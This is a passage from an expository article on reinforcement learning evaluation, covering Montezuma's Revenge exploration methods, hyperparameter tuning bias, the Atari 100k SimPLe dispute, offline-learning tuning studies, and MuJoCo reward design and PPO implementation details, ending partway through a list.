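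Salimans and Chen's trained agent scored 74,500. The best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos of the game. Training their own agent took two weeks on 128 GPUs and used 50 billion frames, about 26 years of continuous play, so they could not repeat it to see how much the result varied.

Salimans and Chen also tested how well the agent coped with disturbances. Up to 30 idle actions at the start did little harm, and most games still reached the demonstrator's score. Sticky actions cut the average score to about 10,000. The researchers believed that no earlier agent had done better under such disturbances, and said that human players also lost points, though fewer.

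This was a legitimate way to build a system that plays Montezuma's Revenge. Applying it to other games requires a person to play each one well, an emulator that can load any saved position, and careful tuning. Salimans and Chen could not find hyperparameters that worked for the full training process on Gravitar or Pitfall.

### Random Network Distillation

In October 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which describes an agent that used neither demonstrations nor saved positions. Their method replaces the pseudo-count with a prediction error. One neural network, whose random weights never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which tends to be small on familiar screens and large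 on new ones.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* described Random Network Distillation (RND) as the first method to exceed average human performance in the game, and reported that it sometimes found all 24 rooms of the first level. Average human performance is a fairly low standard, since later papers put the average player at about 4,750 points and expert players at 34,900.

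According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the bonus also depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and it fades over time because the second network eventually predicts well everywhere.

### Go-Explore

A month later, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced on Uber's website that their algorithm averaged over 400,000 points. They gave the previous best average as 11,347. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) published the full account in *Go-Explore*.

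They blamed the limits of bonus methods on two problems. An agent may leave a promising area half explored and have no incentive to return, because it has already used up the bonuses along the way. The random actions that help an agent explore can also knock it off course while it is returning to a distant place.

Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of places it has reached. Each entry represents a "cell", a group of similar game states, and stores a saved emulator state, the actions that led there and the score so far. In the version without game knowledge, a cell is the screen shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. The algorithm then repeats a simple cycle:

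1. It picks a cell, favouring those that it has rarely visited or that have recently led to new ones.
2. It restores the saved emulator state, which puts the game straight back at that point.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces an old entry if it has found a route with a higher score or a shorter route with the same score.

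This phase uses no neural network. Restoring states also saves computing, and Lehman and colleagues solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the actions from the start of the game.

The result is a list of joystick movements as brittle as the Brute's. In a second phase, called robustification, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a neural network with Salimans and Chen's method, using recordings of Go-Explore's own best games instead of a human's and adding sticky actions and idle starts. Only 40% of attempts succeeded when they trained on a single recording, but all five succeeded with ten recordings per run.

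The final networks averaged 43,763 points. Ecoffet and colleagues then defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held, instead of by shrunken screens. The average rose to 666,474, about 15 times as high. They wrote code to read these features from the screen and favoured the highest level reached when choosing where to explore next. The features were used only to find high-scoring runs, and the final networks still played from pixels alone. Anyone who applied this version to a new game would have to write new features.

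Even the version of Go-Explore without game knowledge was partly tuned to Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues searched over possible settings to choose the size of the shrunken image and its number of grey levels. With the same settings in Pitfall, Go-Explore found 22 rooms and no reward, probably because many of Pitfall's rooms look alike.

In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level without game knowledge, the highest-scoring game exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded those games from the second phase.

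### The dispute over "solved"

The announcement drew many objections, mostly about randomness. Lehman and colleagues had tested their networks only with idle starts, although the sticky-action proposal was a year old. They replied that they had not known the standard had shifted, and within three weeks they published two sets of new results.

| Game and type of cell | Idle starts only | Same networks, sticky actions | Retrained with sticky actions |
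|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, shrunken screen | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, hand-built features | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, hand-built features | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The highest score fell by 85% when the test changed, which supports the critics' point that idle starts are a weak check. Retraining recovered much of the loss, and all the new scores were still well above the earlier records.

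The harder objection was that most of the agents Go-Explore overtook had faced randomness throughout training and had to play their way back to distant rooms, whereas Go-Explore could load a saved state there. Ecoffet and colleagues answered that many applications, especially robotics, train in simulators anyway. Simulators can be made deterministic and their states saved, so they saw no reason not to use these features if the final policy copes with randomness. They proposed separate benchmarks for methods that face randomness only at test time and methods that also face it in training. Lehman and colleagues conceded that RND held the record when training also had to include randomness.

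Restoring saved states is a defensible technique, since it works in any simulator that allows it and requires no knowledge of a particular game. But the scores are not comparable with RND's, because an agent that can load any position it has visited has an easier task. Training in a deterministic simulator can also produce solutions that fail when conditions vary. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of crossing a busy highway that has a footbridge, where the algorithm would find a precisely timed dash across the road that no amount of later training could make safe.

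*First return, then explore*, a 2020 preprint published in *Nature* in 2021, addressed both the settings and the saved states. An automatic procedure now chose how to shrink the screen in each game and adjusted that choice during the search. The paper also introduced a version that never restores a state. In this version, a neural network learns to travel to a chosen cell, so it can train with sticky actions from the start.

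| Year and method of return | Type of cell | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, restored state | Shrunken screen | 43,763 | no reward found |
| 2019, restored state | Hand-built features | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2020, restored state | Shrunken screen | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020, restored state | Hand-built features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2020, learned policy | Hand-built features | 97,728 | 20,093 |

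With the same kind of features, the algorithm scored about one eighteenth as much in Montezuma's Revenge when it returned to earlier states using a learned policy as when it restored them. This was still about eight times the previous best score with sticky actions, 11,618, so the central idea of returning first and then exploring does not depend on loading saved states. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested the learned return only with hand-built features, which raised the score about 40-fold when the algorithm restored states. It is unclear how well the learned return would do without them.

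The researchers also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent given a count-based bonus that used the same features as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. This is good evidence that the method works beyond Atari, but the researchers again chose the features, such as the gripper's position and whether it held the object.

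Later researchers have concentrated on removing this manual work. Gallouédec and Dellandréa, in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, warn that the original Go-Explore can fail completely if its cells are not informative enough, and they replace the cells with a learned representation. *Intelligent Go-Explore* describes the original's hand-designed rules for choosing states and actions as "infeasible in general" and uses large pretrained models to make those choices. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses Go-Explore as a baseline, and it analyses restoring a state separately from replaying the actions that reach it. When episodes have a fixed length, replaying uses up steps and limits how far the agent can get, while restoring uses none.

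### Re-running the exploration bonuses

The bonus methods did not rely on saved states or demonstrations, but researchers had compared them under different conditions. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* that RND's result used 1.97 billion frames, while the original pseudo-count result used 100 million. The underlying learning algorithms also differed.

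They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions and no life-loss signal, averaging over five seeds. The bonuses were RND, two versions of the pseudo-count, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards the agent for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions. They compared these with plain ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network instead of giving a bonus. As is usual, they tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. The table gives their results on seven games, and its pseudo-count results are for the version based on a model called CTS.

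| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-count (CTS) | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
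| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the RND and pseudo-count bonuses raised the score more than sixfold. But with the same agent and the same number of frames, RND, from 2018, was hardly better than the pseudo-count, from 2016. Taïga and colleagues conclude that recent gains in the game may come more from changes in the agent's architecture than from better exploration.

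The gains also did not carry over to other games. Of the seven Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with rare rewards (the first five in the table, plus Freeway and Pitfall), only Montezuma's Revenge showed a clear benefit from bonuses. In Gravitar, every bonus made the agent worse. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised the score in a few and lowered it by about as much in others. Only NoisyNets improved noticeably on ε-greedy overall, but a researcher who judged methods by Montezuma's Revenge alone would have ranked it near the bottom, below every bonus.

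Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge was one possible cause, so Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the CTS pseudo-count on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but not on easy games outside the set. Extending training to a billion frames did not fix the problem either, and only RND gained anything in Montezuma's Revenge.

The comparison has limits, and some of them may understate the value of bonuses. An earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges that the re-run used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had shown to be critical to their final score, so the result does not measure the complete RND agent. Rainbow may also make a bonus partly redundant, because it already trains more often on the experiences from which it has most to learn, including rare rewards.

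Whether a game is hard also depends on the agent. Researchers had classed the seven games as hard because DQN with ε-greedy exploration did badly on them. The stronger Rainbow agent scored 33.6 out of a possible 34 in Freeway with ε-greedy exploration, and no more than 33.7 with any exploration bonus.

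## Hyperparameter tuning and the Atari 100k benchmark

Taïga's team found that exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge gave little benefit in other games. Ordinary hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, raise the same problem in every game. Researchers usually try many settings and report the best score, which tends to be too high even when all the settings suit the game equally well.

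### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Suppose a researcher tries K settings that are equally good, each with a true average score of μ. Training runs with different seeds give different results, so each measured score differs from μ by random noise with standard deviation σ. The researcher reports the highest score. If the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, the expected value of that highest score is

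μ + c·σ, where c = K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴷ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. The factor c depends only on the number of settings.

| Settings tried (K) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess over the true score | 0 | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 2.25σ | 2.51σ |

Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the researcher averages five runs per setting. The standard deviation of each average is then 100/√5, or about 45 points. If every setting truly scores 400, the best of 10 will appear to score about 469 and the best of 50 about 501. Fresh runs of the winning setting would average 400, so researchers can remove this bias by re-running the winner with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

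In practice some settings really are better than others, so the winning setting is partly better and partly lucky, and the bias is usually smaller than in the table. The bias matters most when methods are compared. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, two identical algorithms will appear to differ by 2.25σ on average. Even if the baseline gets 10 settings, a gap of about 0.7σ remains.

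The bias also depends on whether researchers tune separately for each game or once for all games. Suppose they choose the best of 10 settings separately in each of 26 games, with scores on a common scale. Each game's score is then too high by 1.54σ in expectation, and so is the average over games. If they instead choose the one setting with the best average over all 26 games, the noise in that average is σ/√26, and the bias falls to about 0.3σ.

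Tuning hyperparameters for each game also fits them to that game's real features, so it is environment-specific engineering. Some Atari papers did this, including Jaderberg and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2017).

### SimPLe's claim

The best-documented dispute over a tuned baseline in Atari concerns data efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a limited amount of play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) limited its agent to 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play, compared with DQN's 50 million. This limit became the Atari 100k benchmark.

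Their method, Simulated Policy Learning (SimPLe), is model-based, meaning that it learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 decisions.
2. A neural network learns from all the recorded play to predict the next frame and the reward for each action.
3. The agent practises inside this learned simulator, usually in stretches of 50 decisions that start from real recorded situations.

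During training, the agent made about 15.2 million decisions in the simulator and 102,400 in the real game. The simulator took about 32 milliseconds per frame, roughly 80 times as long as the Atari emulator, so the method saves game data but requires a lot of computation.

Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe was more data-efficient than "a highly tuned" Rainbow in almost all games. Rainbow is model-free, meaning it learns directly from stored experience without predicting future frames. In more than half of the 26 games, it needed at least twice as much play to match SimPLe, and in Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. The team used one SimPLe configuration for all games rather than tuning it for each.

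However, they had tuned Rainbow for its score after 1 million decisions, not 100,000, because, they explained, researchers did not generally evaluate earlier methods at such a small budget. This was already a large adjustment, since Rainbow's published settings were meant for 50 million decisions, but the baseline was still tuned for ten times as much data as the comparison allowed.

### Retuning Rainbow

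Two papers re-ran Rainbow with settings suited to the smaller budget. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) introduced data-efficient Rainbow, and *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) introduced OTRainbow, short for "overtrained Rainbow". The main change in both was to train the network more for each decision the agent made.

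| Setting | Standard Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow | OTRainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates | 1 every 4 decisions | 1 per decision | 8 per decision |
| Decisions before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Rewards counted before the estimate takes over | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Network | 3 convolutional layers, 512 hidden units | 2 convolutional layers, 256 hidden units | as standard |
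| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 | as standard |
| Updates within 100,000 decisions | 20,000 | 98,400 | 640,000 |

The last row follows from the first two. Standard Rainbow uses the first fifth of the budget only to collect data and then updates its network 20,000 times, while OTRainbow makes 32 times as many updates from the same amount of play. Kielak also had the agent gradually reduce its random actions over a shorter period of 50,000 decisions.

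The third setting changes the learning target, which in DQN includes only one reward. With a return length of n, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state n decisions later. A reward can therefore influence the estimate for a decision 20 steps earlier in a single update, which helps when there is time for only a few updates.

Data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25% higher after 100,000. Its mean scores over five seeds were higher than SimPLe's in 16 of the 26 games, although the count given in the paper's text is 17. It also took less computation, since it learned from 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

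Van Hasselt and colleagues then changed some of these settings one at a time. Updating every four decisions instead of every one made the score much worse, and using four times as many stored steps in each update did not make up for it. Shortening the return from 20 decisions to 5 also lowered the score, though the agent still did about as well as SimPLe. Scores with returns of 10 and 20 decisions were statistically indistinguishable. These results are good evidence that Rainbow's weakness at 100,000 decisions came largely from how rarely it updated its network.

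Kielak reported a median human-normalised score of 20.4% for OTRainbow, 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline used in the SimPLe paper. OTRainbow beat that baseline in all 26 games, and SimPLe beat it in 20. Compared with each other, OTRainbow and SimPLe each won 13 games. In Freeway, which had been SimPLe's best case, OTRainbow scored 25.0, SimPLe 16.7 and the Rainbow baseline 0.1. OTRainbow took less than 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

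SimPLe's reported scores had also improved in the meantime. Data-efficient Rainbow won 16 games against the scores in the first preprint, but against the revised scores each method won 13. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged in the later version of their paper that the retuned Rainbows performed about as well as SimPLe. Their claim to have trained agents successfully inside a learned video simulator of Atari games still holds, but their claim of a large advantage over model-free methods at this budget does not.

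### Does practice in a simulator add anything?

Both critics also gave a theoretical reason to expect a tie. Kielak argues that simulated experience can contain no more real information about the game than the recorded play the simulator learned from. Simulated experience mainly gives the agent more training updates per real decision, which replaying the stored steps also does. He credits Holland and colleagues with an earlier test, from 2018, in which DQN with extra updates did as well as a model-based agent.

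Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that if a simulator perfectly matches the recorded steps and the agent uses it only from situations it has already seen, the updates are identical to those from replay. An imperfect simulator should therefore do no better. They add that a learned model can help in other ways, for example by letting the agent look ahead from its current situation before acting. Replay cannot do this because that exact situation is rarely in storage.

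The argument therefore applies to one use of a learned model and does not show that models are useless. The evidence also does not support Kielak's stronger conclusion that the extra updates explain most recent progress. He also tested Episodic Backward Update, which replays whole episodes from end to start. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of 25 games, but it beat a version of DQN with more frequent updates in only 14. However, the frequently updated DQN scored below standard DQN in 9 games, so extra updates can also lower scores.

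*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) described the retuned baselines as achieving "comparable or superior performance with far less computation" than SimPLe. Castro notes that by 2023 an agent called BBF had reached superhuman performance within the 100,000-decision budget.

### Medians, means and seeds

The size of OTRainbow's lead depends on how one averages scores across games. The medians below come from Kielak's paper, and the other two rows are calculated from its per-game normalised scores.

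| Summary of the 26 games | Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper | SimPLe | OTRainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.3% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Interquartile mean | 3.5% | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| Mean | 11.5% | 37.5% | 29.1% |

OTRainbow's median score is twice SimPLe's, SimPLe has the higher mean, and their interquartile means are almost equal. By all three measures, the original baseline was far too weak.

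The median of 26 games is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th scores, so it doesn't depend on how high or low the others are. For SimPLe those two scores come from Hero and Asterix, and its median would still be 10.2% if it had scored zero in all 12 games below them. The mean, by contrast, can be strongly affected by a few games. SimPLe's scores of 197% in Crazy Climber and 188% in Boxing contribute 15 of the 37.5 points in its mean.

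The interquartile mean uses far more of the data than the median does, but a very high score on one game cannot dominate it. Researchers normally calculate it from individual runs, so with 26 games and five seeds it averages the middle half of 130 scores. Kielak's paper gives only an average for each game, so the table shows a simplified version.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues used Atari 100k as a case study and found that the single numbers usually reported could lead to substantially different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean and a range of uncertainty around each average.

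SimPLe's results show why a few seeds are not enough to measure an agent's average score reliably. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SimPLe averaged 12.8 over five runs with a standard deviation of 17.2. The standard error of that average is about 17.2/√5, or 7.7 points. In Freeway, the average was 16.7, and the standard deviation was 15.7 because some runs failed almost completely.

This noise would also have made tuning for each game look very effective. Kaiser and colleagues tested several versions of SimPLe, with different simulators, discount factors and lengths of practice. The version they used for their main results averaged 51 points in Kangaroo, while another averaged 482, with a standard deviation of 313 across its five runs. In Krull, the main version averaged 2,205 and another averaged 4,540, with a standard deviation of 2,470. Picking the best version for each game would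 have produced much higher scores, but some of the gain would have come from luck.

### Which games count

Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games by keeping those in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 decisions. They disclosed this rule, and it makes sense for comparing learning speed, since a game in which neither method learns anything cannot show which learns faster. But the selected games make learning from two hours of play look easier than it would across the full Atari suite.

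Castro found that even the ranking of DQN and Rainbow depends on the subset of games. His comparison used five seeds per game and interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals. He recommends analysing results game by game instead of relying on a single average. He also discusses Atari-5 as an alternative, a set of five games that its designers chose statistically so that rankings on it would match rankings on the full suite.

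Training length can also change the outcome. SimPLe's advantage over PPO, one of the two model-free methods in the original comparison, disappeared by 500,000 decisions. Rainbow's standard settings do well after 50 million decisions but badly after 100,000. A result at one budget is therefore weak evidence about another. To check that their agent kept improving, BBF's designers ran it for longer than the benchmark required.

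### One setting for all environments

Atari comparisons take too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so it is hard to know how often ordinary tuning leads to a wrong conclusion. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on six small control problems. They compared four algorithms, two with neural networks and two with simpler hand-built features. They ran each algorithm 250 times with each setting in each environment and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. They then simulated 10,000 research papers, each time drawing a few of those runs, choosing the best setting for each environment and ranking the algorithms.

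| Environment | Wrong ranking with 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With three runs, about half of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms in the wrong order in Acrobot and Cliff World. Some still did with 30 runs, which is more than most deep reinforcement learning papers use.

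Their alternative, the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, makes each algorithm use one setting everywhere:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1, where a score of 0.25 means that 25% of all the runs in that environment did worse.
3. Choose the setting with the best average across environments.
4. Re-run only that setting many times and report those results.

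Re-running the winning hyperparameters gives an unbiased estimate of their performance, which a single round of tuning does not. Averaging over environments also makes the choice of hyperparameters less noisy, for the same reason that tuning on all 26 Atari games together reduces the bias. In the simulation, three tuning runs followed by 250 evaluation runs identified the correct overall order of the four algorithms in all 10,000 trials. This took about 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for the conventional approach with 10 runs, which often got the order wrong.

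The benchmark also showed how much an algorithm's score depended on tuning it separately for each environment. Using one setting for all environments cut scores substantially, by almost 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1 in some simulated experiments. One of the neural-network algorithms looked reliable when Patterson and colleagues tuned it for each environment, but with a single setting it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander. The simpler algorithms' scores fell more than the neural networks' did, which is unsurprising because the simpler algorithms had 72 settings to choose from instead of 48.

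Bellemare and colleagues introduced the practice of tuning on some Atari games and testing on others, but it did not work well here. When the simulated papers tuned on two of the six environments, the ranking varied greatly even with 100 runs per setting. The result does not rule out the practice for larger suites, since two small problems may be too few to represent the other four, but it shows that holding out test environments does not guarantee a stable conclusion.

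Requiring one hyperparameter setting for every environment is a demanding standard. It can be the wrong one for a single task, where a method that does very well after tuning may be more useful than one that is mediocre everywhere. The benchmark estimates how well an algorithm will do on a new problem without tuning. Its scores also depend on which other algorithms and settings are in the comparison. Some later algorithms are designed to use the same settings across very different environments.

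### Settings that fit the seeds

Tuning can also fit settings to particular random seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, used automatic tuning to find good settings, then ran those settings on 10 new seeds. They tested random search, which tries settings at random, and DEHB, which gives many settings a short trial and continues only the promising ones. Each method had a budget of 10 full training runs. In Acrobot, the score is the average cost per episode, so lower is better.

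| Tuning program in Acrobot | Tuning seeds | Cost on tuning seeds | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |

DEHB found the settings that scored best during tuning, but they did more than four times worse on new seeds. Random search scored slightly worse during tuning and much better afterwards. Using more tuning seeds helped random search but not DEHB in this task, and in several other cases using more than three seeds made results worse, perhaps because it made each evaluation a harder problem for the tuning program. These results come from two small tasks, Acrobot and Pendulum, and varied widely between repetitions, so the exact ratios mean little. The gap between performance on tuning seeds and new seeds also appeared in larger tests on simulated robots and procedurally generated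 games.

A comparison is unfair if a paper reports its own method on the seeds used for tuning and the baseline on new seeds, because the new method can score higher without being better. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, the same tuning budget for every method, and full reporting of both. They found that most papers did not report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing.

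Their results also support tuning. In their sweeps of individual hyperparameters, the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, so leaving a baseline at its default settings can badly hurt its performance. Good tuning need not take many runs. On three procedurally generated games, DEHB matched or beat a published agent's settings with 64 runs, while the original researchers had used 810.

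Good settings may also fail to transfer. Johan Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this in *On the Consistency of Hyper-parameter Selection in Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Castro, a co-author, reports that hyperparameter sensitivity and the resulting ranking of algorithms varied widely between environments. The ranking could also change with the length of training.

### 160,000 policies from fixed datasets

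The largest study of these effects concerns offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without interacting with the environment. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with 10 algorithms on 114 datasets covering simulated robots, mazes and Atari games.

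They first ran the original code for several algorithms with the published settings, or the settings for the most similar dataset, and then compared the results with those of their own tuned versions. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the algorithms' ranking. IQL moved ahead of BCQ across the 49 shared datasets. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often sits near the bottom of published rankings, but after tuning it ranked around the middle on robot and maze tasks. On Atari, a version that imitates only the better recordings came first.

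In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, changing the hyperparameters affected the score more than changing the seed did (83% with outliers removed). Among the best quarter of settings, the two effects were about the same size. Running more seeds therefore cannot fix a comparison in which one method's hyperparameters were poorly searched. On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

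Omi and colleagues also tested how the choice of datasets affects the results. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 robot and maze datasets at each of several sizes and checked whether the overall winner still came first.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

A different winner here means that another algorithm came first by both the interquartile mean and the average shortfall from expert performance. For each of three algorithms, a search could find a subset of 10 or 12 datasets that put it first by a clear margin. An influential paper on one of those algorithms, Decision Transformer, used 12 datasets for its robot tests. Readers could not tell from the number of datasets whether its researchers had picked them to win, though that number does not suggest that they did.

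The study itself tuned for each environment, giving most algorithms about 200 trials on every dataset. Its rankings therefore compare the methods after a large search, not with default settings on a new task. To reduce the effect of lucky runs, Omi and colleagues averaged the scores of the best quarter of settings for each dataset instead of reporting only the best. On the robot and maze tasks, the resulting ranking agreed closely with one based on separate runs with new seeds.

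## Simulated robots: code details, survival bonuses and simple baselines

Besides Atari games, researchers often test reinforcement learning on simulated robots, where the agent sets the torque at each joint. The standard tasks reward a robot for staying upright as well as for moving, so an agent can earn a respectable score without going anywhere. Some details in the algorithms' code, barely mentioned in the papers, have also changed scores more than the ideas the papers proposed.

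### What the robots earn points for

MuJoCo is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. In 2016, OpenAI's Gym library introduced a set of locomotion tasks built on it, and hundreds of papers have used them since. Hopper is a single leg with a torso and a foot, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with 17 controls.

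The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, from the organisation that maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, defines the reward for each step as

1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared controls).

The 1 is a survival bonus, which the robot receives for every step it stays upright. Speed is in metres per second, and the last term discourages violent movements. The episode ends when the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or 8 simulated seconds.

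A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode collects the full survival bonus, gains nothing for speed, and loses at most 0.003 points per step for using its three controls, each between −1 and 1. It scores between 997 and 1,000 points, about a quarter of the documentation's reward threshold of 3,800. A Hopper that lunges forward at 2 metres per second and falls after 200 steps scores only about 600. An agent that has learned to stand will therefore lose points when it first tries to hop, and it may go back to standing still. To reach 3,800, the Hopper would have to average about 2.8 metres per second without falling.

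The bonus is larger in Humanoid. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that this task gives 5 points per upright step, so a humanoid that stands still earns nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had measured learning speed by the number of episodes an agent needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points. An agent can reach 2,500 points by standing for 500 steps. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

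HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and a heavier control cost, with a weight of 0.1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a robot that falls loses only the distance it would have covered afterwards.

Ending an episode when the robot falls works like the life-loss signal in Atari, since the learner assigns no value to the future after a fall. The 1,000-step limit is different because the robot could have continued. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail. If a Hopper earns 3 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing is worth about 3 / (1 − 0.99), or 300 points. Code that treats the time limit as a fall replaces this 300 with 0. The Hopper's observations don't include the elapsed time, so the learner has no way to distinguish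 the cases where the same posture is worth 300 from those where it is worth 0.

The tasks have also changed over time. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists errors that remained until version 5. Robots received the survival bonus even on steps when they had fallen, a penalty for contact forces was always zero, and one robot's right foot had less than half the friction of its left. With the default settings, the bonus error affects only the final step of an episode, but scores from different versions are still not strictly comparable.

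### PPO's clipped objective

John Schulman and colleagues published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017 as a refinement of their earlier Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and it became one of the most popular algorithms in the field. Both methods run the current policy for a while, estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average, and make the better actions more likely. The difference they estimate is called the action's advantage, A.

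These estimates come from the old policy, so they are reliable only for new policies that behave similarly. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO maximises the average of ρA while limiting how far the action probabilities may move, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Enforcing this limit takes expensive calculations. PPO drops the limit and instead maximises the average of

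min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, the objective grows as the probability rises to 0.6 and then stops growing. PPO therefore has no incentive to go further on the strength of that one estimate.

This clipping was widely credited with PPO's higher scores. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) found two problems with that explanation. First, clipping does not strictly limit the size of an update. At the start of an update ρ is 1 for every action, so the first step is the same as without clipping, and its size depends on the learning rate and the slope of the objective. On Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the supposed limit of 1 + ε. The average KL divergence stayed small, but how it changed over training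 depended on code details unrelated to clipping.

The second problem was that those details also raised the scores.

### Adding and removing the details

Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard PPO code with the published description and found nine additions that the paper had left out or barely described:

1. It clips changes in the value network, which predicts future rewards, much as it clips the policy.
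2. It divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
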